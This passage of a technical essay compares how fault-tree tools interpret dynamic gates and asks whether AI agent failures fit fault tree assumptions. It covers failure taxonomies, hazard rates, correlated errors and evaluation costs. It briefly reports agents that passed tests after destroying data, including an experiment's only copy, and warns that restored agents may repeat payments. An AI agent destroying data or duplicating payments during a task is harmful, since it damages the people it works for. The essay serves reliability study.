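A simulator must resolve every nondeterministic choice during a run. According to *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2019), the simulator DFTRES supports models with such choices only if the choices cannot affect the result. DFTRES also relies on DFTCalc to convert fault trees, so agreement between the two tools is weak evidence that they interpret the gates correctly.

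The general-purpose simulator modes rejects models with open choices by default. It can instead try many randomly chosen ways of settling them and report the lowest and highest results. Apart from sampling error, this range lies within the true one and may be narrower, because modes may not have tried the choices that give the most extreme results. A user can also tell modes to settle choices as they come up. Hahn and colleagues allowed this and also let modes return estimates that had not reached the required precision. It then solved more problems, but gave wrong answers to many others for which it had previously reported an error.

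### One Petri net for all the readings

Junges and colleagues translate each tree into a Petri net, in which transitions move tokens between places. When B fails, a token appears in the place "B failed". Each gate has transitions that fire at once when the right places hold tokens. The net is the same for every tool, and only two settings change: which transitions have priority, and whether the net settles a conflict between equal ones at random or leaves it open. (The exclusive PAND gate, which ignores simultaneous failures, has its own small piece of net.)

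In PAND(OR(A, B), B), after B fails, one transition can mark the OR gate as failed and another can mark the PAND gate as fail-safe. Storm's rules give the OR gate priority, so both inputs of the PAND gate have then failed and it fails too. If the transitions have equal priority, either may fire first, so the PAND gate may become fail-safe instead.

The net grows only in proportion to the tree. For a railway crossing's tree with 103 nodes, the net has 376 places and 378 transitions, and Storm built it within a second. Storm can export the net to the editor of GreatSPN, an established Petri net tool.

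The paper also proposes its own reading, in which the engineer chooses between an inclusive and an exclusive PAND gate, and FDEP gates pass on failures before any order-sensitive gate reacts to them. This reading excludes trees that contradict themselves. Suppose a gate Z fails if A fails strictly before B, and Z's failure causes B to fail. If A fails, Z and B fail at the same instant as A. But then A did not fail strictly before B, so Z should not have failed.

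Even a single tool's documentation may be inconsistent. Junges and colleagues found that a 1999 algorithm, supposedly equivalent to Galileo's formal definition, gives different results for some trees in which a gate triggers an FDEP gate.

### Differences in numerical method

Two programs that interpret the gates identically can still give different answers because of rounding or because one stops too early. Many model checkers compute the probability of eventual failure by value iteration. They start from zero, improve the value for every state in repeated passes, and stop when the values hardly change, which does not guarantee that the values are close to the true ones.

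For example, suppose a repairable system fails in each cycle with probability 10⁻⁷, is retired with the same probability, and otherwise returns to its starting state. Its probability of failing before retirement is therefore 0.5. Each pass of value iteration adds about 10⁻⁷ to the estimate at first. A program that stops when the relative change drops below 10⁻⁶ will run for about 900,000 passes and return 0.083.

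Hahn and colleagues used this stopping threshold in the 2019 comparison, which ran nine tools on 100 problems, most of them from outside fault tree analysis. They counted a result as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value. On a model with known numerical problems, the model checkers Storm, ePMC and mcsta returned wrong results with their default settings. PRISM instead stops with an error if its values have not settled after 10,000 passes. For such models, users could select Storm's exact or error-bounded methods.

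Trees without repair largely avoid this problem because their chains have no cycles. Uniformization for a fixed mission time also largely avoids it. The risk is greatest when an analyst computes the MTTF of a repairable tree or the probability that something eventually happens in it.

By default, the simulator modes runs until it reaches the required precision with 95% confidence, but in the comparison it often hit the 30-minute limit first. Confidence intervals from rare-event simulation can also miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level implies.

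The competition's organisers computed the reference values with the most trustworthy method available for each model, then invited the participants to challenge them. The participants found one error, which came from translating a model into another format. But most of the tools read models that were already Markov chains or similar automata. Translating a fault tree into one of these fixes the meaning of its gates, so the competition mainly tested the calculations and was unlikely to reveal a disagreement about PAND or SPARE gates.

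### When a tool cannot express the tree

When a tool lacks a feature that a tree needs, it usually gives an error message rather than a wrong number. Wrong numbers can arise when an engineer redraws the tree to work around the missing feature.

| Feature | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subtree as a spare | no | yes | yes |
| Two SPARE gates with the same primary | no | yes | no |
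| Trigger that works only with a given probability | no | no | yes |
| Order-forcing gate over other gates | yes | no | yes |

A DFTCalc user who needs to force an order between subtrees might try cold SPARE gates. This often works for basic events, but Junges and colleagues reject the claim that SPARE gates can always replace an order-forcing gate. Comparing tools is only meaningful if the redrawn tree means the same as the original.

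### Documented disagreements

Researchers have published numbers for few real disagreements between tools. The clearest example is in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis* (Katoen, 2023), a conference talk by one of the researchers behind Storm. The tree is PAND(OR(A, B), B), with failure rates of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. For a mission of length 1, DFTCalc gives a failure probability of 0.0175 and Storm gives 0.3935, more than 22 times as high.

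Both values are easy to check by hand. In Storm, B's failure always makes the OR gate fail, so the top event occurs whenever B fails, with probability 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935. In DFTCalc's automata, B's signal reaches both gates at the same time, and the PAND gate becomes fail-safe before the OR gate can send its signal. The top event then requires A to fail before B, which has probability 0.0175. Neither program reports an interval, so the user has no warning that another value is possible.

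The tools agree on the standard examples, but that doesn't show they treat every gate the same way. In the cardiac assist system, for example, a failed crossbar switch makes both processors fail at once, and the CPU unit fails regardless of which processor is taken to fail first. Examples like this don't test how a tool handles simultaneous failures in a PAND gate.

The largest set of shared models is FFORT, a public collection of fault trees hosted by the University of Twente. Katoen reports a comparison of Storm, DFTCalc and DFTRES on 369 FFORT benchmarks, covering both unreliability and MTTF. Storm solved more benchmarks in one second than either of the others solved in one hour. The comparison measured speed, not how often the three programs gave different answers. Counting those differences across FFORT, with the trees sorted by whether one event can reach two inputs of an order-sensitive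 gate, would show how much they matter in practice.

### Testing a tree

Running PAND(OR(A, B), B) with the rates above shows how a tool treats simultaneous failures. A result of 0.3935 means that the tool counts them as satisfying the PAND gate, and 0.0175 means that it does not. Users can test DFTCalc in a browser with the University of Twente's *DFTCalc Web-Tool*.

The next step is to search the real tree for places where the reading could matter:

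- a PAND gate with two inputs that a single event can reach, directly or through an FDEP gate;
- two SPARE gates that share a spare and can lose the units they are using to the same event;
- a SPARE gate inside another gate's spare.

A tree that has none of these and uses only static, PAND, SPARE and FDEP gates should give the same result under all the readings. If a tree has one of them, the user can compute the lowest and highest unreliability with DFTCalc or Storm. Equal values mean that the open choices do not affect the result, but the fixed rules still could, as PAND(OR(A, B), B) shows.

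To test those as well, the user can separate the simultaneous failures by a short delay. In the triggered PAND example, a SPARE gate with T as its primary and a cold spare with rate 1,000 fails on average 0.001 time units after T. If T triggers A and this SPARE gate triggers B, then A always fails before B when T occurs first, and both DFTCalc and Storm should give 0.548. With A and B swapped, they should give 0.231.

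Programs that simplify the tree before solving it need a similar check. For instance, with inclusive gates, the rule that removes an AND of PAND(B, C) and PAND(C, B) is wrong if one trigger causes both B and C. Katoen reports that researchers have proved 22 of the 29 rewrite rules correct with a theorem prover, but the proofs do not cover SPARE and FDEP gates. Solving a small tree with and without simplification shows whether the rules match the gate definitions the tool uses.

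If the two orders give clearly different results, the engineer has to find out what the real system does when it loses both parts at once. If the engineer cannot determine this from the documentation, the higher of the two unreliabilities is the cautious choice.

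## Whether AI agent failures meet the assumptions of a dynamic fault tree

In this section, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model interprets a goal, plans subtasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises what it does next. Software called the harness runs the tools and assembles the context, which is the text the model reads at each step. Some agents consist of several models that send each other messages.

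AI agent systems have features that a dynamic fault tree can represent. Suppose a second model reviews every refund before an agent pays it. If the agent gets an amount wrong, the error goes through if the reviewer has already crashed, but not if the reviewer crashes after rejecting it. A PAND gate can represent this dependence on order. However, a literature search in December 2026 found no published dynamic fault tree of an AI agent. The closest match was a static failure expression for three agents and a voter, in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026).

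The argument that an engineer could draw and solve such a tree rests on five premises:

1. Agent failures form a finite list of basic events.
2. Each basic event has a stable rate.
3. The events are independent except where gates connect them.
4. Failures are permanent, or a repair removes them where they occurred.
5. The system splits into weakly connected parts.

Without the first three, the calculated unreliability has no clear meaning. The last two mainly keep the calculation small.

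### A finite list of failures

Several studies have classified the failures and faults of AI agents. Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 failure modes by closely studying 150 traces (complete records of runs), then used them to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sorted 385 faults in agent software into 34 types. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identifies four failure patterns in 900 traces. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, sorted 1,184 failed runs of coding agents into nine types, and only 0.6% of the runs fell under "other".

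A short list of failure modes can cover nearly everything in a sample, but its entries are often symptoms, and a basic event has to be a cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 44 of these runs the symptom was "incorrect verification", one of Cemri's modes. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabricated fact in 16, a corrupted handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. In a fault tree, "incorrect verification" would therefore be an intermediate event with several different events below it. A language model annotated the runs, and no one has yet checked its annotations against those of humans, so the exact counts are provisional.

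Humans don't fully agree on the categories either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose a primary category for each failure from only four options, and their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues also found an event missing from the usual lists. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model provider stopped the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The published labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to a different agent. The finding comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on the annotation. The event is also unusually conventional for an agent failure, because a component stops and everything that depends on it stops too.

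The length of the list worries me less than missing entries would worry a hardware engineer. The harder problem is that one entry can have many consequences.

The most common failure type in the coding runs, at 30.7%, is the false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. A basic event must always affect its gates in the same way, but false premises do very different damage. For example, an agent may be wrong about the current directory or about who approved a payment. An engineer can split "false premise" into the few beliefs that matter for one fixed task, but there is no such list for a general-purpose agent.

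### Stable failure rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute a human would need for the task. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord found that a constant rate fit the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. A constant rate implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

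Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull distributions to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which would mean the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The shape parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This evidence led Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord also noted that the Weibull curve gives a task length for 99% success that is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

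However, a curve of this kind can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.2 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour. Agents then complete 47.7% of one-hour tasks and 34.4% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would give only 22.8% for two-hour tasks, so the rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

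*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) avoids the problem by using repeated runs. In the example, the probability of completing the same one-hour task twice is also 34.4%, the same as the probability of completing a two-hour task once. If the failure rate fell during a task, completing two short runs would be less likely than completing one long run, because each short run would include the risky beginning. If the rate rose, completing two short runs would be more likely.

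Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval that indicated a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older release, runs from different batches all indicated a rising rate. In the newer release, this held for three of the five models that could be tested this way, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If the second assumption is wrong, the apparent rise may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats task length purely as a difficulty rating, which explains the data about as well without any failure rate.

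Counting steps instead of human minutes doesn't settle whether the error rate is constant. In the coding runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and a mean of step 12, while failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. A constant chance of error per step with the same mean would put the median at step 8, so these figures don't establish that the rate is higher early on. Failed runs are also long partly because the agents carry on after the error. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, and found no difference in how closely they followed the usual path at 10, 25 or 50% of the run. Some of the early errors in the coding data may therefore come from tasks that the agent had little chance of completing.

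Phase-type distributions and simulation can handle a changing failure rate, so a changing rate would not by itself rule out a fault tree. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model with a separate baseline for each of 20 steps. Finding a rate that applies across systems is harder. Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three harnesses on the same coding tasks, and success ranged from 19% to 45%. GPT-5 succeeded on 34% of tasks in one harness and 45% in another. A failure rate is therefore specific to a combination of model, harness and task.

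### Independence between models and between steps

Redundancy helps only if the copies fail separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

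Pairwise correlations understate how often all models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 language models missed 5.2% of the problems, while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.6%. The measured rate comes from only 17 such problems, but its 95% interval, 3.0 to 8.1%, excludes the predictions.

Reliability engineers conventionally represent common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the copies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a beta factor of about 0.46 from an experiment in which nine model judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones. For diverse electronics, the expected range under the safety standard IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05.

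Suppose three agents vote, each is wrong with probability 0.1, and the vote fails when at least two are wrong. With independent errors, the vote fails with probability 0.028. A beta factor of 0.05 raises this to 0.030, and one of 0.46 raises it to 0.055. With the higher factor, adding agents cannot bring it below 0.046. *More Agents, More Reliable?* adds another lower limit, the voter's own failure probability, because the system also fails whenever the voter does.

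A fault tree can still model these failures. If someone has measured the probability of the common cause, an engineer can add it as a basic event that feeds all three agents.

Dependence between the steps of a single run is harder to reconcile with the assumptions of a dynamic fault tree. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of numbers and had them keep a running sum, one number per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible.

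In a standard dynamic fault tree, a working component's failure rate changes only when a SPARE gate activates it. Modeling a rate that rises with each earlier error requires a custom Markov chain. But this rise largely disappeared in models that reason at length before they answer. One of them, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. For such models, treating steps as independent may be a fair approximation on simple, repetitive work.

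### Errors that agents undo

Many agent errors never become failures. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Failed runs received visible error signals about as often as successful ones, but the agents responded to a signal in only 37% of the failed runs, compared with 92% of the successful ones.

An agent's error can often still be repaired, but the time for doing so is usually short. After the decisive error, the median failed run had one step left before it became unrecoverable, meaning that no correct recovery followed. In 39% of failed runs there was no such step, but in 239 of the 1,184 there were more than ten.

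The split into covered and uncovered failures could represent this, but the coverage rates differ from those for hardware. The hypercube covered 95% of processor errors. Zhao and colleagues used a separate model to identify which unfinished coding runs had already become unrecoverable. It detected 28.8% of them when given the task's requirements and 18.2% when given only the task's name.

Errors that produce no message are harder to repair. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery rates were 37% lower when a tool returned plausible but wrong output than when it returned an explicit error.

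Repairs also tend to miss the cause. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, 68 contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and agents acted on it in seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often repairs fail. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

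Repair also makes the calculation harder, because it adds cycles to the chain and rules out pruning irrelevant failures.

### One model and one context

If every step uses the same model, an event such as "the model misunderstands this kind of request" can contribute to failure at every step, and the smallest module that contains it may be the whole tree. Solving the tree separately for each combination of shared events works only if there are few shared events.

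The context is a worse problem because later steps can read whatever an earlier step writes there. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused erroneous information in 74 of 95 runs. The error stayed within one kind of state, such as the plan or the messages between agents, in only ten runs. Typically, a false belief entered the plan, went to another agent in a message, and led to an action.

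This also casts doubt on simple Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the present state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) groups an agent's steps into a handful of states and estimates the transition probabilities from traces. On seven sets of test traces, the fitted chains predicted the probability of success by each step to within 0.053. But Markov chains had generated those traces, so the test shows that the program can recover such a chain, not that real agents behave like one. In another test, the next state in each trace depended on the last two states. The check on success times accepted all 15 of these sets, and only a separate check for memory rejected them. A good fit to success times is therefore weak evidence that an agent's next step depends only on its present state.

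Designers can deliberately separate the parts. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve an action by majority. When all three relied on the same faulty source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Giving them different model names reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The simulation's rules largely determine these figures, so they illustrate the benefit of separation but do not measure it in real agents.

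### The best case: fixed workflows

The premises fare much better if the agent does not choose its own course. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines agents by the fact that they don't follow a set plan. Many companies could do without that freedom for a task such as paying refunds, where the harness can fix the steps and let the model fill in each one. The parts of such a workflow correspond closely to gates:

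- A permission check in front of the payment tool gives an AND gate, since a wrong payment requires both a wrong request and a check that lets it through.
- A retry is a cold spare.
- A reviewer that has to be running when an error occurs gives a PAND gate.
- An outage at the model provider is the trigger of an FDEP gate, with every step that calls the model as a dependent event.

If each step has a defined output that is either acceptable or not, the list of basic events is finite. If each step also starts with a fresh context and receives only checked results, errors have fewer ways to spread. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) extends this approach by splitting work into small steps and having several agents vote on each.

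Correlated errors reduce the benefit of retries. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each of which fails with probability 0.01, so that 9.6% of runs fail. If the harness detected every failure and retried the step once, with an independent chance of failure, only 0.1% of runs would fail. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, gives a rough idea of how dependent retries are in practice. Models that omitted a required step in a failed run carried it out in 44 to 89% of their other runs of the same task, depending on the model. If retries succeeded at those rates, between 1.1 and 5.4% of the workflow's runs would fail. That is still a clear improvement, but detection matters more. With a checker that caught only 29% of errors, like the monitor of the coding runs, 6.9% of runs would fail even if every retry succeeded.

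A human reviewer can be added to the tree as another component with its own failure probability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests this but doesn't test it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who reads the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures they studied, and that a task description with fixed limits could have addressed 67%. These are judgments about past runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

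Someone still has to draw the tree and find the numbers. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which breaks agent systems down into failure paths, relies on manual work for this. Finding the rates takes more effort than drawing the tree. By the rule for simulation runs given earlier, if a step fails with probability 0.01, measuring that probability to within 10% takes about 38,000 attempts at the step, and the measurement may have to be repeated whenever the model or the harness changes.

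## An agent failure tree sized for each method

An invented workflow shows the limits of each method. An agent system splits a job lasting 1 time unit into 20 parallel subtasks, each with its own automatic checker. A subtask makes at most one error, at rate 0.1, and its checker crashes at rate 0.01. A working checker catches the error. If the checker crashes before the error occurs, the error goes uncaught and the whole job fails. I chose these rates for easy arithmetic, and they don't describe a real agent.

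The top event is an OR of 20 gates of the form PAND(checker, error), so the tree has 40 basic events.

### Twenty identical subtasks

One subtask goes wrong with probability

(0.01/0.11)(1 − e^(−0.11)) − e^(−0.1)(1 − e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.000466,

and the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000466)²⁰ ≈ 0.0093. A static tree would give 0.0188, about twice as much.

| Method | Size |
|---|---|
| Plain Markov chain | 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, working states |
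| Chain without irrelevant failures | 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, working states |
| The same, counting identical subtasks | 231 working states |
| Modules | 20 chains of 4 states |
| Simulation, 10% margin | 41,000 runs |

While the job is running, each subtask is in one of four conditions: nothing has happened, the checker is down, an error has been caught, or an error has been caught and the checker has since crashed. Twenty subtasks therefore have 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ combinations. Pruning merges the last two conditions, because a checker no longer matters once it has caught the only error. This leaves 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, and a single list of their probabilities still takes 28 gigabytes. Counting only how many subtasks are in each of the three remaining conditions reduces the number of combinations to 22!/(20! · 2!) = 231.

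Splitting the tree into modules makes the problem trivial. The method of Basgöze and colleagues gives each PAND gate its own small Markov chain, but the subtasks are identical, so one chain is enough for all of them.

### One event that disables every checker

Now suppose all the checkers call the same online service, which fails permanently at rate 0.01. In the tree, this is an FDEP gate with the outage as its trigger and the 20 checkers as dependent events. The outage never causes an error directly, so differences in how the tools handle simultaneous failures don't matter here.

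The subtasks are no longer independent, and the smallest module is the whole tree. An engineer who overlooked this would give each checker a combined failure rate of 0.02, solve the 20 gates separately and get 0.0184, which is 25% higher than the exact answer of 0.0147.

The independent calculation is too high because an outage tends to spoil several subtasks at once, and the job can only fail once. With redundancy, it is too low. If the job survived one bad subtask and failed at two, the exact failure probability would be 0.0026, while the independent calculation would give 0.00016, about a sixteenth of that.

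The exact answer comes from fixing the time s of the outage. Given s, the subtasks are independent again, and each comes through with probability

g(s) = e^(−0.1) + (10/11)(1 − e^(−0.11s)).

The first term covers a subtask that makes no error, and the second an error that a working checker caught before the outage. The job's failure probability is then

1 − e^(−0.01)(1 − 0.000466)²⁰ − ∫₀¹ 0.01 e^(−0.01s) g(s)²⁰ ds ≈ 0.0147.

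An early outage does far more damage than a late one, so solving the tree once with the outage and once without it would not be enough.

The Markov chain can also handle this change with the same 231 working states. After the outage, each subtask is either safe or has no checker and has not yet had its error, and the chain already has states for all those combinations. A program may not find these 231 states, however, because the usual rule for swapping identical subtrees doesn't apply when they share a trigger. Joining small automata one subtask at a time would produce the 231 states without that rule.

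### Subtasks that differ

Real subtasks are rarely identical. One might look up an address while another drafts a contract. If each has its own error rate, the program has to track them separately instead of just counting them, and the chain again has 3.5 billion working states and about 70 billion transitions.

Storm can still compute bounds from part of the chain, as Hensel and colleagues describe. If the error rates stay near 0.1, exploring up to seven relevant failures leaves a gap of less than 0.0006 between the bounds, about 4% of the answer, but it takes about 13 million states, which is a lot for a tree that fits on one page.

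The integral does much better, since g(s)²⁰ becomes a product of 20 different factors. With error rates spread evenly from 0.005 to 0.195, which keeps the average at 0.1, it gives 0.0145. But setting it up requires noticing that fixing one time makes the subtasks independent, and each further shared event whose timing matters adds another dimension to the integral. Simulation handles the new rates without that insight or any change to the method.

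### Error rates that depend on history

In the tree so far, an error in one subtask has no effect on the others. Some evidence suggests that an agent's errors lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs and found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of this effect may arise only because some runs are harder than others. If steps were independent within each run, but 5% of runs had errors in half their steps and the rest had errors in 1%, a wrong step would still be 16 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one.

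Suppose the effect is real and the subtasks share a context, so that the first error in any subtask, even one that a checker catches, raises the rate of every other error from 0.1 to 1. With identical subtasks and no shared outage, the failure probability rises from 0.0093 to 0.046. The 231 states are still enough, because they already record whether a checker has caught an error.

This change is much more damaging when the subtasks differ. The simple integral no longer works, because the subtasks now influence one another throughout the job. The bounds also become loose, because a job now averages more than eight errors instead of two and most runs leave the explored part of the chain. The full chain would still work in principle, but it has 3.5 billion states, so simulation is the only practical method left.

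A finite chain can no longer be used when the error rate depends on what the context says. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists a context window of a million tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, and no program can give every possible text of that length its own state.

A designer could restore a finite memory by showing the model only its last N turns. If only the correctness of those turns matters, there are 2^N histories to track. Sinha and colleagues tried this sliding window on their running-sum task, and models kept going for longer with smaller windows. They note that the method suits only tasks without long-range dependencies, which excludes much of the work people want agents to do.

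A simulator can track any history, but it still needs a rule for how that history changes the error rate. If nobody can write that rule, the remaining option is to run the agent.

### What 26,000 real runs would cost

By the rule given earlier, estimating a failure probability of 0.0147 to within 10% takes about 26,000 runs of either the simulated tree or the real agent.

For the tree, that means drawing about a million random numbers, which a laptop does almost instantly. More simulated runs only bring the estimate closer to the tree's own value of 0.0147, so the extra precision is no use if the tree models the agent incorrectly.

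Real runs avoid that problem, but they are expensive. The table shows published costs per task multiplied by 26,000. The first two rows use medians across many agents from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). The other rows use Artificial Analysis's November figures for coding agents.

| Task and agent | Cost per run | 26,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, median agent | $0.44 | $11,000 |
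| Fixing software issues, median agent | $3.26 | $85,000 |
| Coding, Gemini 4 Neon | $6.86 | $178,000 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5.5 | $12.61 | $328,000 |
| Coding, Claude Fable 5.2 | $15.47 | $402,000 |

These totals treat the whole job as one benchmark task. If each of the 20 subtasks were as large as a coding task, the last row would come to $8 million. Ndzomga reports that costs on the software issues also vary between agents, from $0.08 to $32 per task.

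Evaluators have already paid for samples of nearly this size, but divided them among several systems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, spread over nine models and nine benchmarks. In the average of 268 runs per model and benchmark combination, a failure with probability 0.0147 would occur about four times, and the margin of error for its estimated probability would be as large as the estimate.

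So a company could afford to measure a failure probability of about 1% directly, at least for a cheap agent. But measuring a probability of one in a million would take 384 million runs, which would cost $169 million at 44 cents each.

Measuring the basic events and using the tree to combine them can take fewer jobs. Each job contains 20 subtasks, so if they are identical, fewer than 200 jobs are enough to measure the error rate to within 10%. Measuring the shared outage to the same precision takes 38,000 jobs, because each job offers only one chance to observe it. A rougher estimate would be enough, since the outage accounts for little more than a third of the failure probability, and the service's own logs might supply one without any extra jobs.

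Someone also has to recognise the failures, and counting only the runs that fail their final test would miss some. Rahman and colleagues found runs that passed even though the agent had destroyed data, in one case the only copy of an experiment.

### Whether a running agent can be copied

Importance splitting could reduce the number of runs by copying those in which a checker has already failed. In the version with the outage and identical subtasks, a job has a 0.18 probability of reaching a point where some subtask has no checker and has not yet made its error. From there, the job fails with probability 0.08. If the two stages could be estimated independently, about 6,100 partial runs for each would give the 10% margin, and together these are less than half the original 26,000 runs. With checkers and a service ten times as reliable, splitting would need about 47,000 partial runs instead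 of 257,000 full ones.

To do this, an evaluator has to save everything that a copy needs to restart, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies for simulated networks. An agent's context is text and easy to copy, and if the model samples its output at random, the copies will diverge on their own. The files and running programs on the agent's computer are harder to copy, but *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves both in about 11 milliseconds, restores them in about 2, and starts up to 64 copies from one saved state. Older systems take around a second to save, which hardly matters in a run of many minutes.

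Saving only the files is simpler but restricts the agent. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk and the matching context after every turn of a coding agent. This is enough because it forbids background processes, so nothing is left running between turns. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps a debugger open has to restart it after going back to saved files.

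SPROUT resumes failed attempts from the middle and solves more tasks than four fresh attempts do, with about half the tokens or fewer. However, its success rate does not estimate the agent's reliability, because SPROUT chooses where to resume after seeing why the attempt failed and writes the first action of the new branch. To estimate reliability, splitting would have to choose where to copy attempts without that knowledge and let the agent continue every copy unaided.

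It also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. In the invented workflow, the harness can log which checkers are down. For a general-purpose agent, a second model could look for mistakes instead, but when Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, the best one found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A small model trained to do this did better.

Importance sampling needs no copies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it to a language model's continuations of one fixed prompt. Over a long agent run, the weight is the product of one ratio per token, so 10,000 ratios of just 1.001 give a weight of about 22,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations, which requires access to them.

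Remote services are the main obstacle to copying. An agent may have changed a customer's record or sent a payment, and a saved copy of the agent's own computer doesn't include those changes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records an undo step for each remote change and can return the agent and a database to an earlier point together. Two copies cannot safely share a database, so Planarian bars a forked copy from using it unless the service supports separate branches. An evaluator could still run the copies one after another, undoing each copy's changes before starting the next. But Planarian's prototype covers only database operations, and it refuses any request it cannot undo.

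Payments are especially awkward because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by giving each request a key, but the model writes its request again and may word it differently, so the keys may not match. A safe test of the refund agent would therefore need a simulated bank, and the accuracy of its estimate would depend on how closely that bank matched the real one.
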